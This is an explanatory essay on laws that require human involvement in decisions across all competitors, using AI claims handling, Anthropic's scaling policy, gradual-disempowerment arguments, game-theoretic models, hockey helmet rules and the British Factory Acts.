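# Rules that require human involvement from everyone, as a remedy for the competitive cost of keeping it

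## What is a mandate for human involvement, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A human-involvement mandate is a binding rule that requires all competitors to have a person make or review a decision, perform a task, or be present while it is done. Such rules are older than artificial intelligence. Airlines, for example, must put two pilots in cockpits where automation does much of the flying. The rules have a new use now that AI systems can take over decisions people used to make. A person, firm or state that keeps humans in its decisions may fall behind rivals that do not, and a rule binding all of them is one way to remove that disadvantage.

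Suppose two health insurers sell similar policies in the same American state. One has people read each claim and decide whether to pay, while the other lets an AI system decide. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* reports a promised cut in the time some insurance tasks take, from 30 to 60 minutes down to two or three. This isn't a measured average, but if it held for 100,000 claims a year, the insurer with human examiners would spend 50,000 to 100,000 hours on them, and its rival about 3,300 to 5,000. The automated insurer can then charge less, and most customers never meet a claims examiner anyway.

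Each insurer here is a principal, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf someone or something makes a decision. Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system so that no person makes or performs it. An examiner who reads an AI summary and then decides for herself has not delegated the decision. The competitive penalty is the disadvantage a principal suffers because it keeps humans involved and its rivals do not. The absolute cost is the money, speed or quality a principal gives up by keeping humans involved, even when every rival does the same. If the state makes both insurers employ examiners, neither can undercut the other by firing them, though a third insurer exempt from the rule could undercut both. The absolute cost remains, because customers of both insurers still pay the examiners' wages.

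National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) summarises several state laws of roughly this kind. Iowa lets AI do the initial review when a doctor asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must make any denial or downgrade. From January 2027 Georgia will forbid an AI system to issue an adverse decision until a clinical peer has taken part in a review, and Utah will require the person who denies a treatment on medical grounds to exercise independent judgment. All three laws restrict only refusals, so insurers can still use AI for approvals and keep much of the time it saves. In Florida a bill to require human review of every claim denial passed the House but failed in the Senate, so an insurer there that keeps its human examiners does so at its own expense.

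It is harder to say how many insurers have delegated decisions to AI. IBTimes UK cites a 2024–25 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners in which 84 percent of health insurers used AI for sensitive processes such as prior authorisation and fraud detection. That figure does not distinguish insurers that use AI to draft decisions from those that let it make them.

### Restraint that rivals do not share

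An insurer could keep its examiners out of conviction, but competition can make such a promise hard to keep. The AI developer Anthropic is a recent example, though its promise concerned the pace of development and not human decision-making. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that under the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The third version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that unilateral pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. One executive told TIME that he saw no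 sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The commitments to delay that survived depend on what rivals do. Anthropic still promises to hold back if it has a significant lead. It also promises to hold back if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can show they have catastrophic risk under control, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. In the second case, the company is promising to meet a standard that everyone else meets, and a mandate would assure it that they do.

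The example is less clear than it looks. By the company's own account, no rival had yet forced it to choose, so it gave up the pledge in anticipation of that pressure. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have little to do with rivals: its capability thresholds proved ambiguous, and some of the safeguards it had in mind may be impossible for any single company to build. A firm that drops a burdensome promise also has an interest in blaming its competitors.

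Unilateral restraint also continued. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, delayed early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI for research on future models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards legislation for frontier AI, including speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A firm can therefore accept a competitive disadvantage for a while, but Anthropic is asking for a law so that its competitors are restrained too.

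### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the insurer's predicament to whole societies. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. The paper argues that the importance of this dependence is easy to miss because nobody has yet seen the systems run without it. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative.

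AI then becomes the cheaper or better option in one role after another. Firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind firms that cede control, and lose investment to them. Workers and employers stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. States come to draw their revenue from AI profits and need their citizens less. Companies that profit from automation spend some of the money shaping policy and opinion in its favour, and the state becomes a weaker check on the economy just when people need one. None of this requires an AI system to plot or want power. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, even while output grows and the economy looks healthy.

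Kulveit and colleagues' remedies include regulations that mandate human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. Such measures sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. If only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose populations have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps", perhaps on the way to something more robust.

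All of this is an argument with many steps rather than an empirical finding. The step that matters most for a mandate is the claim that firms which keep close human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage. That claim is based on reasoning about incentives, without any measurement of how large the disadvantage is. It is easy to believe for routine insurance paperwork, but for a hospital board or a foreign ministry the size of the disadvantage is unknown.

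### Sending an AI to compete instead

Perhaps people do not need to stay involved in decisions at all, because each of them could have an AI that competes on their behalf and passes the gains on to them. The best-known statement of this hope is *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals are not those of the people it affects) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is "flexible" if the humans can decide later how to use it.

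Christiano builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor. If unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent, the humans can be divided into 99 groups that each control as much as the AI. If each group then acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, and humans together keep 99 percent. The groups can match the unaligned AI because an AI aligned with them can copy whatever it does to gather resources and direct those resources to them instead.

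Christiano calls the assumption a good enough approximation to act on, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The last is that people may care about things other than long-run influence. An AI with 1 percent of resources could end up with roughly 10 percent of the influence if it devotes everything to the future and humans devote only a tenth of what they have. The problem is more serious when people care about how they acquire resources, because a competitor without such scruples can pull ahead. Christiano writes that strong preferences of this sort probably break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

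The wish to make a decision oneself is a preference of this sort. If the owners of the first insurer want only profit, an aligned AI can copy the rival's automated claims department and they lose nothing. Now suppose they want people to decide who gets treatment, and want this for its own sake. The AI may reach the same verdicts people would have reached, as fast as the rival's system, but letting it decide would still sacrifice what the owners valued, which was that people did the deliberating. If they keep people deliberating, they fall behind the rival.

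How much this matters depends on which decisions people care about. Flexible influence works well for someone who wants only to choose the final ends, since they can let an AI earn the money and then decide how to spend it. It works less well for people who also want to make the decisions along the way, such as how to run the company or command the army. Christiano expects such complications to be small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources, but he says he is not confident. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai separately worried that an AI that defers to its user's short-term preferences will also defer to the user's mistakes, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. On his view, keeping a person in charge is a competitive disadvantage even for people who don't especially value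 making the decisions themselves.

In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three things that are separate in the strategy-stealing picture: labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When a parent hires a security guard, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's care directs it, and the children are what the parent values. At the limit of what technology can do, Carlsmith expects biological humans to be wildly uncompetitive in almost every kind of work. He gives little weight to the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, because it assumes that people will still be able to pay them. Keeping human labour important in the long run would take "massive constraints on competition", which he does not favour. He thinks human values might remain competitive even if AI does the work, although he sees serious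 problems there too.

Carlsmith's claim is about a limit and has no date attached, so it does not settle whether a mandate is worth having in the next decade. It suggests that the competitive penalty will grow as the technology improves, and that a mandate would have to withstand rising pressure. His three-way division also shows that wanting to decide for oneself is a distinctive case, because the work of deciding is part of what the person values, and they cannot hire someone else to do it.

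### Requirements already in law

Constraints on competition of this kind are less unusual than they sound. Mark Zuckerberg has imagined a world in which everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. In *Human-by-Law*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2026) asks what good that would do if a human lawyer must still file the motion. He sorts the legal privileges of humans into five kinds.

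| What the law settles | Example | What it leaves to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Occupational licences: a federal court upheld a North Carolina restriction that treats drone operators' maps and models as surveying, which needs a licence | Helping a licence holder |
| Who must be present | Two crew members on US freight trains | Much of the driving |
| Who decides | A doctor makes the final diagnosis | Summarising all the evidence |
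| Who controls the machine | A pilot and a copilot on commercial aircraft | Much of the flying |
| Who bears responsibility | Corporate officers certify regulatory filings | Preparing the filing |

Rinehart estimates that licensing alone covers around a fifth of all jobs. Lawmakers continue to add rules, such as a Rhode Island law that requires grocery stores to staff one checkout for every three self-checkouts. The five kinds of rule require very different amounts of human involvement. A licensing rule prevents a machine from offering the service independently. A firm may be able to satisfy a responsibility rule with just a signature from someone who understood little of what the machine did, which meets the letter of the law but does little else.

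### Two reasons for requiring a person

Most of these rules rest on an instrumental reason, the belief that having a person involved makes the outcome better or safer. Hillary Cassel, who sponsored the failed Florida bill, gave this kind of reason when she said a qualified professional should check what the AI had produced before an insurer refuses a claim. The other reason is intrinsic, the belief that human involvement matters in itself, whatever its effect on the outcome. People hold this kind of view if they would refuse to let a machine try them for murder, even one with a better record than any jury.

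An instrumental reason for human involvement no longer holds once machines do well enough. In a hypothetical example, an AI system issues 10,000 refusals, of which 500 are wrong. A human reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 1 percent of the sound ones. That leaves 250 errors and adds 95, so the total falls from 500 to 345. Then the system improves until only 100 of its 10,000 refusals are wrong. The same reviewer now leaves 50 errors and adds 99, so the total rises from 100 to 149. This reviewer stops reducing the total once the system's error rate falls to about 2 percent.

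The instrumental reason for human review holds only while a person and the machine together do better than the machine alone. It can therefore lapse before the machine is flawless, but it does not lapse merely because the machine does better than a person working alone. Review stays worthwhile for longer if a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful payment. A regulator who relies on this reason should compare results with and without review from time to time, taking those harms into account, and be willing to drop the requirement once review no longer helps.

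Kulveit and colleagues also value human participation as a means to an end, because institutions that depend on people have to go on serving them. But a better claims system does not weaken this reason, and may even strengthen it by making people easier to replace. The reason would lapse only if societies found another way to keep their institutions answerable to people who no longer do the work.

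The intrinsic reason for human involvement does not depend on error rates. If it matters that citizens judge a fellow citizen, it matters just as much when a machine would judge more accurately. The reason is weaker in some settings than in others. It looks weak for claims handling, because a patient who needs an operation mostly wants the right answer quickly, though some would want a refusal to come from a person who can be made to explain it. As machines improve, people also give up more accuracy and speed by deciding for themselves. A mandate spreads that loss over every competitor but does not reduce it.

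## When does binding everyone remove the penalty?

The best-known argument for binding all competitors comes from ice hockey. In 1969, after a stick injured the brain of Boston Bruins player Teddy Green, *Newsweek* reported on why professionals still played without helmets. One player admitted that it was foolish but said he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't", and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear helmets. Another player, Don Awrey, said that seeing Green had persuaded him to start wearing one. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) noted that Boston's television viewers knew Awrey still played without a helmet.

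Robert Frank, an economist at Cornell University, explained the mechanism in a column for the Taipei Times (2005). A player without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which makes his team more likely to win, but he is also more likely to get hurt. Once his opponents take off their helmets too, his team loses its advantage and everyone still bears the extra risk.

Schelling analyses such cases as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by going without a helmet, whatever the others do, yet everyone does better when more of the others wear one. Once a group reaches some size k, its members gain by wearing helmets together even if nobody else joins them. People outside the group gain more than its members do, so every member has a reason to leave.

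*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) extends the point to any competition in which reward depends on rank. It offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But most would choose four weeks of holiday while others have six over two weeks while others have one. Frank calls housing a positional good, because people judge it largely by comparison, and holiday time a nonpositional one. People therefore spend too much on houses and take too little time off. This happens only because comparison matters more for houses. If it mattered equally for both, the standing a person gained from a bigger house would be offset by an equal loss of standing from shorter holidays.

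A firm that hands decisions to AI may be making a similar trade. It gains an advantage that exists only relative to its rivals, and it gives up human involvement, which its owners may value regardless of what those rivals do.

### What hockey players did

Economists usually infer what people value from what they choose, so a hockey player who skates without a helmet seems to value winning above safety. Frank replies that the rules people support may be better evidence. In his column, he asserts that players left to themselves "invariably" skate without helmets, yet almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. On South Carolina Public Radio (2009), he said they would vote for one unanimously. The column cites no such ballot, and neither does Schelling's article, which relies on the player in *Newsweek* as evidence.

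Most National Hockey League (NHL) players already wore helmets before the league required them, without any assurance that their opponents would do the same. Puck Junk's *Helmet Holdouts* (2019) puts the share of players without a helmet at about 30 percent in the 1978–79 season, just before the rule. The rule covered only players who entered the league after 1 June 1979, and anyone with an earlier professional contract could sign a waiver. The last player without a helmet retired 18 years later, according to Sports Illustrated (2017).

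Visors are a better test of Frank's claim because the players' union asked its members about them. In 2009 members were "heavily" against making visors compulsory even for newcomers, according to Associated Press' *NHL GMs meet in Toronto* (2013). About 59 percent of players wore one that year, up from 15 percent in 1998–99, according to The Hockey News' *Visor usage in NHL levels off*. By 2013, 72 or 73 percent wore one, and a union survey found a "clear majority" for the newcomers' rule, according to NBC Sports' *NHL makes visors mandatory for new players*. Most players were therefore wearing visors before a majority supported the rule.

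This shows that a regulator cannot assume competitors want to be bound just because they all do something risky. It does not refute Schelling, because a visor may reduce a player's edge less than a helmet did, and a rule for newcomers would not have protected one veteran from another. Kashdan and Klein's critique of Frank's work disputes, among other things, his assumption that voluntary change fails to fix such problems. The adoption of helmets gives their objection some support, although nearly a third of players still went without one after a decade of voluntary change.

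### A small model

Imagine a market of similar firms, each of which either keeps people in its decisions or delegates them to AI. Delegation has three effects on a firm:

- It wins ground worth r from rivals that have not delegated.
- It saves c, the absolute cost of human involvement.
- It costs the firm v, the value its owners place on having people involved.

All three are in the same units, say millions of dollars a year. Assume that only differences between rivals count towards r. A firm that is the only one to delegate gains the full r, and a firm that keeps its people while every rival delegates loses r. If all the firms do the same thing, none of them gains or loses any of r.

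Suppose a share x of a firm's rivals delegates. The firm's payoff is −rx if it keeps its people and r(1 − x) + c − v if it delegates. Delegating therefore changes its payoff by r + c − v for any x, so the firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. If every firm delegates, none gains ground on the others, and each firm's payoff is c − v, compared with zero if every firm keeps its people.

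A mandate leaves firms better off exactly when v lies between c and c + r. If v is lower, the firms prefer a world in which all of them delegate, and if it is higher, each firm would keep its people without a law.

If r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3, each firm gains 6 + 1 − 3 = 4 by delegating, whatever the others do. So they all delegate, none gains an advantage over the others, and each ends up 3 − 1 = 2 worse off than if all had kept people involved. A rule that requires every firm to keep people involved prevents this loss.

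Suppose AI then improves, so that delegation saves 4 instead of 1. The owners still value human involvement at 3, so universal delegation now leaves each firm 4 − 3 = 1 better off. A mandate would make every firm worse off by its owners' own standards. It would still remove the competitive penalty but not the absolute cost, which now exceeds the value the owners place on human involvement.

Better AI may also raise r. If r rises from 6 to 9 while c stays at 1, the mandate is still worth 2 to each firm, and firms need it more because keeping people voluntarily costs them more. The case for binding everyone weakens with growth in the saving that firms would enjoy even if all of them delegated, not with fiercer competition.

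The model also requires owners to value human involvement for its own sake. A bank might instead keep human advisers because its rivals have dropped theirs. It values being different, and would lose that if a law made all banks employ advisers. When v is entirely relative in this way, firms lose none of it if they all delegate. Each firm then gains c, so a mandate always leaves them worse off.

Schelling notes an effect in the other direction. A rule can change how people feel about the act it requires. Wearing a helmet voluntarily may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a manager who has people check the machine's work may look old-fashioned until the law requires it of everyone. A mandate could then be worth a little more than one would estimate from the numbers alone.

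### Outsiders and cheats

Few laws reach every competitor, since some are foreign, exempt or lawless. If these outsiders make up a share m of a firm's rivals and all of them delegate, a firm that complies loses r × m. Without the mandate, everyone would delegate and each firm would lose v − c. A complying firm is therefore better off under the mandate only while r × m is less than v − c.

In the first example, 6 × m must be less than 2, so m, the outsiders' share of the competition, must stay below a third. Schelling's k is therefore about two-thirds of the firms. With a quarter of rivals outside, each complying firm loses 1.5, which is still better than losing 2, and each outsider gains 2.5. The shares should measure how much business rivals can take, since one large foreign firm may matter more than twenty small exempt ones. They can also change if outsiders use their advantage to grow.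 Charges on foreign rivals are one way to reduce what outsiders gain.

Firms covered by the law also need to be monitored. Defection means breaking or leaving a shared rule to gain an advantage over those who keep it, and in the first example it is worth 4 to any firm that goes undetected. To deter a firm that weighs gains against expected losses, the chance of detection multiplied by the sanction must be at least r + c − v. If inspectors catch one defector in ten, the sanction must be at least 40, rising to 70 once c reaches 4.

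The table shows how a rising c affects the mandate when r stays at 6 and v at 3.

| Saving from delegation (c) | What a mandate on everyone is worth to each firm | Outsiders it can tolerate | Gain from defecting | Sanction needed at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Under 1/3 of rivals | 4 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | Under 1/12 of rivals | 5.5 | 55 |
| 4 | −1 | None | 7 | 70 |

Better AI raises the temptation to defect because it increases c, and probably r, without making owners care more about keeping people involved. Each one-unit increase in c lowers the value of the mandate by one unit and raises the gain from cheating by the same amount. In the middle row, firms still want the rule, but it can survive very few outsiders and needs a heavier sanction than before.

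A firm's assets also limit the sanction it can pay. A firm worth 50 cannot pay 70, so the regulator would have to catch at least 14 percent of cheats instead of 10 percent. That may be difficult if the AI's decisions look to outsiders like a person's.

The gain from defecting may depend on how many other firms comply, although the model assumes it is constant. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where a captain who ignores the quota catches more whales the more strictly everyone else observes it. If claims handling works the same way, a sanction that deters cheating when few firms comply will be too small when most do.

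Schelling also describes problems that need little or no policing. Once everyone in a town has moved to daylight saving time, nobody gains by staying on the old clock. A human-involvement mandate might become self-sustaining in the same way if customers came to expect a person and left any firm that didn't provide one. The model does not produce that result, so a government that counts on it should have some evidence that customers care enough to leave.

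### When no court can enforce the rule

No authority can fine governments the way a government can fine a firm, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing. Each state must prefer to stay in, given what the others would do if it left. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, works out how many states can keep such a treaty when all of them face a prisoner's dilemma. His main requirement is that threats be credible, meaning that if a state leaves, the others must want to carry out the punishment rather than renegotiate and overlook the offence.

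His result fits the model if we replace firms with states. Suppose four states with r = 6, c = 1 and v = 3 agree to keep people in their decisions, and their only punishment for a state that leaves is to abandon the rule and delegate too. If one leaves, each of the remaining three has one delegating rival out of three and loses 6/3 = 2. Each would also lose 2 by abandoning the rule, so carrying out the threat leaves them no worse off. The threat is therefore credible, and no state leaves.

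With five states, the threat fails. If one deserts, each of the other four loses only 6/4 = 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would lose if they abandoned the rule. The deserter knows they will keep the rule, so it leaves and gains 4. In general, full compliance holds without outside enforcement only while each state has at most r/(v − c) rivals, which here means three. The same calculation set the limit on outsiders at a third. A group large enough to do well despite one outsider therefore cannot credibly threaten to break up over one, so it cannot stop a member from leaving.

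The limit loosens as v − c shrinks. For 200 states to comply, the treaty could be worth at most about 0.03 to each, compared with 2 in the agreement among four. Barrett's central finding is likewise that nearly all the world's states can sustain full cooperation by themselves only when there is little to gain from it. In one of his own examples, five countries would each gain 11 if all cooperated, but only two sign. Those two get 2 each, while the three that stay out get 6 each.

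Barrett shows that even if every state honoured each treaty it signed, too few would sign, because sovereignty leaves them free to refuse.

Nearly every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but Barrett argues that industrial countries would have banned these chemicals on their own because the benefits were so large compared with the costs. It was harder to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to non-members, and the treaty used trade sanctions against non-members to do both. By the same reasoning, a treaty requiring human control over something no government wants to delegate could be widely signed but change very little.

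Barrett's theory assumes identical countries and describes when all of them will cooperate, so it doesn't rule out partial agreements that do some good. He also warns against applying it to firms within one legal system, because courts can enforce agreements between those firms. The two insurers described earlier could therefore rely on a mandate that two rival states could not.

### Competitors who want different things

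So far every competitor has valued human involvement equally. Suppose instead that in a market of ten firms, seven have v = 3 and three have v = 0, with r = 6 and c = 1. Without a law, all ten delegate. A law that binds all ten makes each of the seven better off by 2 and each of the other three, which place no value on human involvement, worse off by 1. The net gain is 11.

Exempting those three would be fairer to them, but it would defeat the mandate. Each of the seven would then have three outsiders among its nine rivals, exactly a third, and would do no better than if there were no law. The seven could instead pay the three to comply, since 3 out of their combined gain of 14 would cover the loss. Schelling makes a similar point about groups whose members differ, where some cannot gain from joining unless the rest share the benefits with them. But the seven would need to know which firms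 place no value on human involvement, and any firm that expects compensation has a reason to claim that it is one of them.

If no firm values human involvement, firms have no reason to want a mandate, because each gains 7 by delegating alone and 1 when all delegate. Patients or citizens may still want one. The Iowa, Georgia and Utah laws on insurance refusals look more like this case, since they protect patients and do not depend on what insurers prefer. As with a limit on pollution, the benefit to the public has to justify the cost. Binding everyone still helps, because a firm would be 7 worse off if it alone had to keep people, but only 1 worse off if its rivals had to as well. However, deterrence is harder from the start, since at 10 percent detection the sanction must be 70 even while c is only 1.

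Some firms will support a mandate because it keeps out rivals. An established insurer with hundreds of claims examiners may care nothing for human involvement and still want the law to require it, because its most dangerous rival is a start-up that employs no examiners. Suppose the insurer could save 1 by delegating but would still lose business worth 5 to the start-up. A mandate that keeps the start-up out leaves the insurer 4 better off, even if v is zero. Frank's advice to look at the rules people support would mislead a regulator in this case. Kashdan and Klein complain that he overlooks public choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how interest groups and officials use government for their own ends. Schelling pointed out in a footnote that the people trying to organise a common restraint may be conspirators setting up a monopoly.

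A mandate can hurt customers even when no firm is trying to exclude anyone. If competition forces firms to pass their savings on, then when all firms delegate, customers gain c and each firm loses all of v. With c = 4 and v = 3, firms would gain 3 from a mandate and their customers would lose 4. Firms would sincerely support the mandate, even though it would do more harm than good.

The people who write a rule can also exempt themselves from it. Red Deer Advocate's *NHL competition committee agrees on mandatory visor use* reports that five team owners and five players agreed to require visors for new players while letting current players choose. This did newcomers little harm, because they had already worn visors in junior, college or European hockey. Exempting established insurers from a rule that requires human examiners would do newcomers much more harm, since the established insurers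 could automate while every new competitor had to hire examiners.

A regulator can learn something about established firms' motives by offering terms that keep the duty but make it easier for small firms to meet, such as letting small insurers share a pool of qualified reviewers. An established firm that wants people to make these decisions has little reason to object to such terms, while one that mainly wants fewer rivals has good reason to.

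## What did limits on working hours achieve?

Laws on working hours are the longest-running example of a restraint that binds all competitors. A Victorian millowner who sent his workers home at six could lose orders to a neighbour whose machines ran until half past eight. Britain passed a serious limit in 1833, but it took another twenty years to pass one that cotton mills could not easily evade.

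### The British factory day

According to Marx in *Capital Volume One*, Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but voted no money to enforce them. Marx fiercely opposed the millowners, though he took much of his account from government factory inspectors' reports. The Factory Act of 1833 created those inspectors. It covered cotton, wool, flax and silk mills, and set a factory day from 5:30 in the morning to 8:30 at night. Within those 15 hours, nobody aged 13 to 17 could work more than 12, younger children could eventually work no more than eight, and adults could work any number.

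The Act limited how long each young person worked but not when. A mill could send a boy out for an hour, bring him back and send him out again, so that its machines ran all day and no inspector could tell how long he had worked. Millowners called this working by relays. Some owners who obeyed the law complained to Parliament that competitors were gaining an advantage by breaking it.

A second Act, in 1844, counted everyone's hours from the moment the first child or young person started work in the morning. It required common mealtimes and made mills set their clocks by a public one. It also extended the 12-hour limit for young people to women. The law still set no limit for men, but they could do little in a mill without women and children working beside them, so their day generally fell to 12 hours too.

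The Ten Hours Act of 1847 cut the limit to 11 hours, and then to 10 from May 1848. Millowners went back to relays, claiming that the 1844 Act had never clearly forbidden them. Marx reports that by April 1849, 114 mills in inspector Leonard Horner's Lancashire district used relays and generally ran for 13½ hours a day. On 14 March 1850, Lord Ashley, who had long campaigned for shorter hours, read out in Parliament what mill managers had told Horner (Hansard, *House Of Commons*). One manager had said, "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all if relays were allowed."

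Horner brought ten prosecutions over relays, and magistrates supported him in only one. Many magistrates were millowners. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge proposed a relay scheme and an inspector refused it. Eskrigge later sat as a magistrate in the case of another spinner who had adopted the same scheme. He acquitted the man and then introduced the scheme in his own mill.

In February 1850 a test case reached the Court of Exchequer, one of the country's highest courts. Baron Parke said the judges strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays, but that the words of the Act did not clearly do so. Parliament responded that summer with a simpler rule. Women and young people could work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, and all had to take their hour and a half of meals at the same time. The working day rose to 10½ hours, with 7½ on Saturdays, but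 the law became easier to enforce. An inspector who found a woman at her loom at seven in the evening could now tell that the law was being broken without working out when she had started.

This left out younger children, whom mill owners could still use to keep men working late. Parliament closed that gap in 1853. The 10½-hour day soon became customary for men as well, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, a later history.

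A clear rule still had to be enforced. Hansard also records an MP named Cobbett describing how William Bracewell, who owned large cotton mills near Colne, had people watch the road so that he heard of an inspector while the man was still miles away. An inspector called Jones therefore came at night by a roundabout route, with police, and found women and young people at work soon after half past five. He brought 66 charges. The magistrates heard five in six hours and convicted on four, and Bracewell's lawyer then offered £20 if Horner would drop the rest. Magistrates had given Bracewell the lowest possible penalties after an earlier prosecution. Apparently, his chance of conviction and his likely fine were both too small to deter him.

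Opponents of the ten-hour day had predicted that production would fall by a sixth and that foreign rivals would take the trade. Ashley replied that Britain had exported 12 percent more cotton cloth in 1848–49 than in 1845–46. That is weak evidence, because trade was recovering from a severe crisis and many mills were evading the law with relays. The years after 1853 are a better test because relays had ended. Marx, a critic of the industry, called its development up to 1860 wonderful. Yet according to an inspector's report of 1855, Prussian factory workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. British mills could evidently bear a limit that foreign competitors did not share, partly because, as Ashley said, they had sped up their machines.

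### Who wanted to be bound?

Twenty-six pottery firms in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government in 1863 for a law limiting children's working hours. They regretted the effects of long hours, but said "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among themselves. Marx quotes the petition in a footnote as proof that competition leaves individual employers no choice. Parliament brought potteries under the Factory Acts soon afterwards.

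Wedgwood was a large firm and may have expected the law to hurt smaller rivals more. We can't tell from the petition alone. But in another case in the same footnote, it was the smaller firms that wanted a legal limit, after a voluntary agreement had failed them. When cotton became expensive, the millowners of Blackburn agreed to work short time until November 1871. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, took advantage of the reduced output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

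Other manufacturers tried hard to stay outside the rules. Silk firms told Parliament in 1833 that they would have to close if they could not employ young children for ten hours a day, and they won a carve-out (an exemption from a rule for a class of firms or uses). A later inquiry found their claim false. Parliament still renewed the exemption in 1844 for children aged 11 to 13, this time on the ground that silk work needed delicate fingers.

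Workers had a collective problem too. In 1848 Horner and his deputies questioned 10,270 men in 181 factories. About 70 percent favoured a ten-hour day, and hardly any wanted the old 12 hours, although many had lost a quarter of their pay as hours fell. Horner supported the law, and men questioned by an inspector may have guessed which answer he hoped for. But even some men working 12 to 15 hours said they would prefer ten hours for less money. They kept working long hours because somebody unemployed would take their place if they refused.

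The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill explained the workers' position in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He imagined workers who would all benefit if everyone's day were cut from ten hours to nine, because employers would pay nearly as much for the shorter day. But a worker who insisted on nine hours while the others worked ten would lose his job or, at best, a tenth of his wages.

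An informal agreement might not last either. Suppose the daily wage is ten shillings and stays there when nearly everyone moves to nine hours. Anyone who works a tenth hour then earns about eleven shillings. If enough people do that, employers can go back to paying ten shillings for ten hours, and those who wanted the shorter day must give it up. Mill wrote that "what some did from choice, others would soon be obliged to do from necessity." In such a case, a law gives effect to the workers' judgment of their own interest rather than overruling it.

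Mill offered a legal nine-hour limit as an illustration and said he would not recommend such a law at the time. He would have preferred a nine-hour custom that left people free to work longer, and he thought it would do no harm if only a few of them did so. His argument also assumes that shorter hours would not reduce wages much or make the industry lose its markets. He called this a question of fact in each case.

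### Long hours as a signal

The same thing can happen among people who are in no danger of poverty. Partners in a large law firm share its income, so each of them gains when the others work hard. They want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who will keep working hard as partners. They cannot observe that trait directly, so they look at how many hours an associate bills, and associates respond by working longer than they would like.

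A law firm associate who cuts her own hours looks less committed than her colleagues. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) call this a rat race in *Rat Race Redux*, and found evidence of it in data they collected from two large law firms. If everyone's hours fell together, nobody could draw that conclusion about her, so she might welcome a general limit that she would never adopt alone. A firm that cut hours by itself would tend to attract the lawyers least inclined to work hard.

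Two firms are a small sample, but *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* reports a similar pattern. Young lawyers averaged 50.32 hours a week in America's larger cities and 48.26 elsewhere, while middle-aged male lawyers showed little difference. Young lawyers have the most to prove, and they have more rivals in a big city. They may also have more work to do there. If employers came to treat heavy use of AI as a sign of ambition, people who prefer to make decisions themselves could feel pressure to use it, much as associates feel pressure to work long hours.

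### The French 35-hour week

France provides the best modern evidence on what an hours rule costs. A reform announced in 1998 cut the standard week from 39 hours to 35 with no loss of pay, which amounts to an 11.4 percent rise in hourly wages. It was mainly meant to reduce unemployment by sharing out the work. Firms with at least 20 workers had to comply in 2000 and smaller ones in 2002, and the government cut payroll taxes on low wages for firms that reduced their hours.

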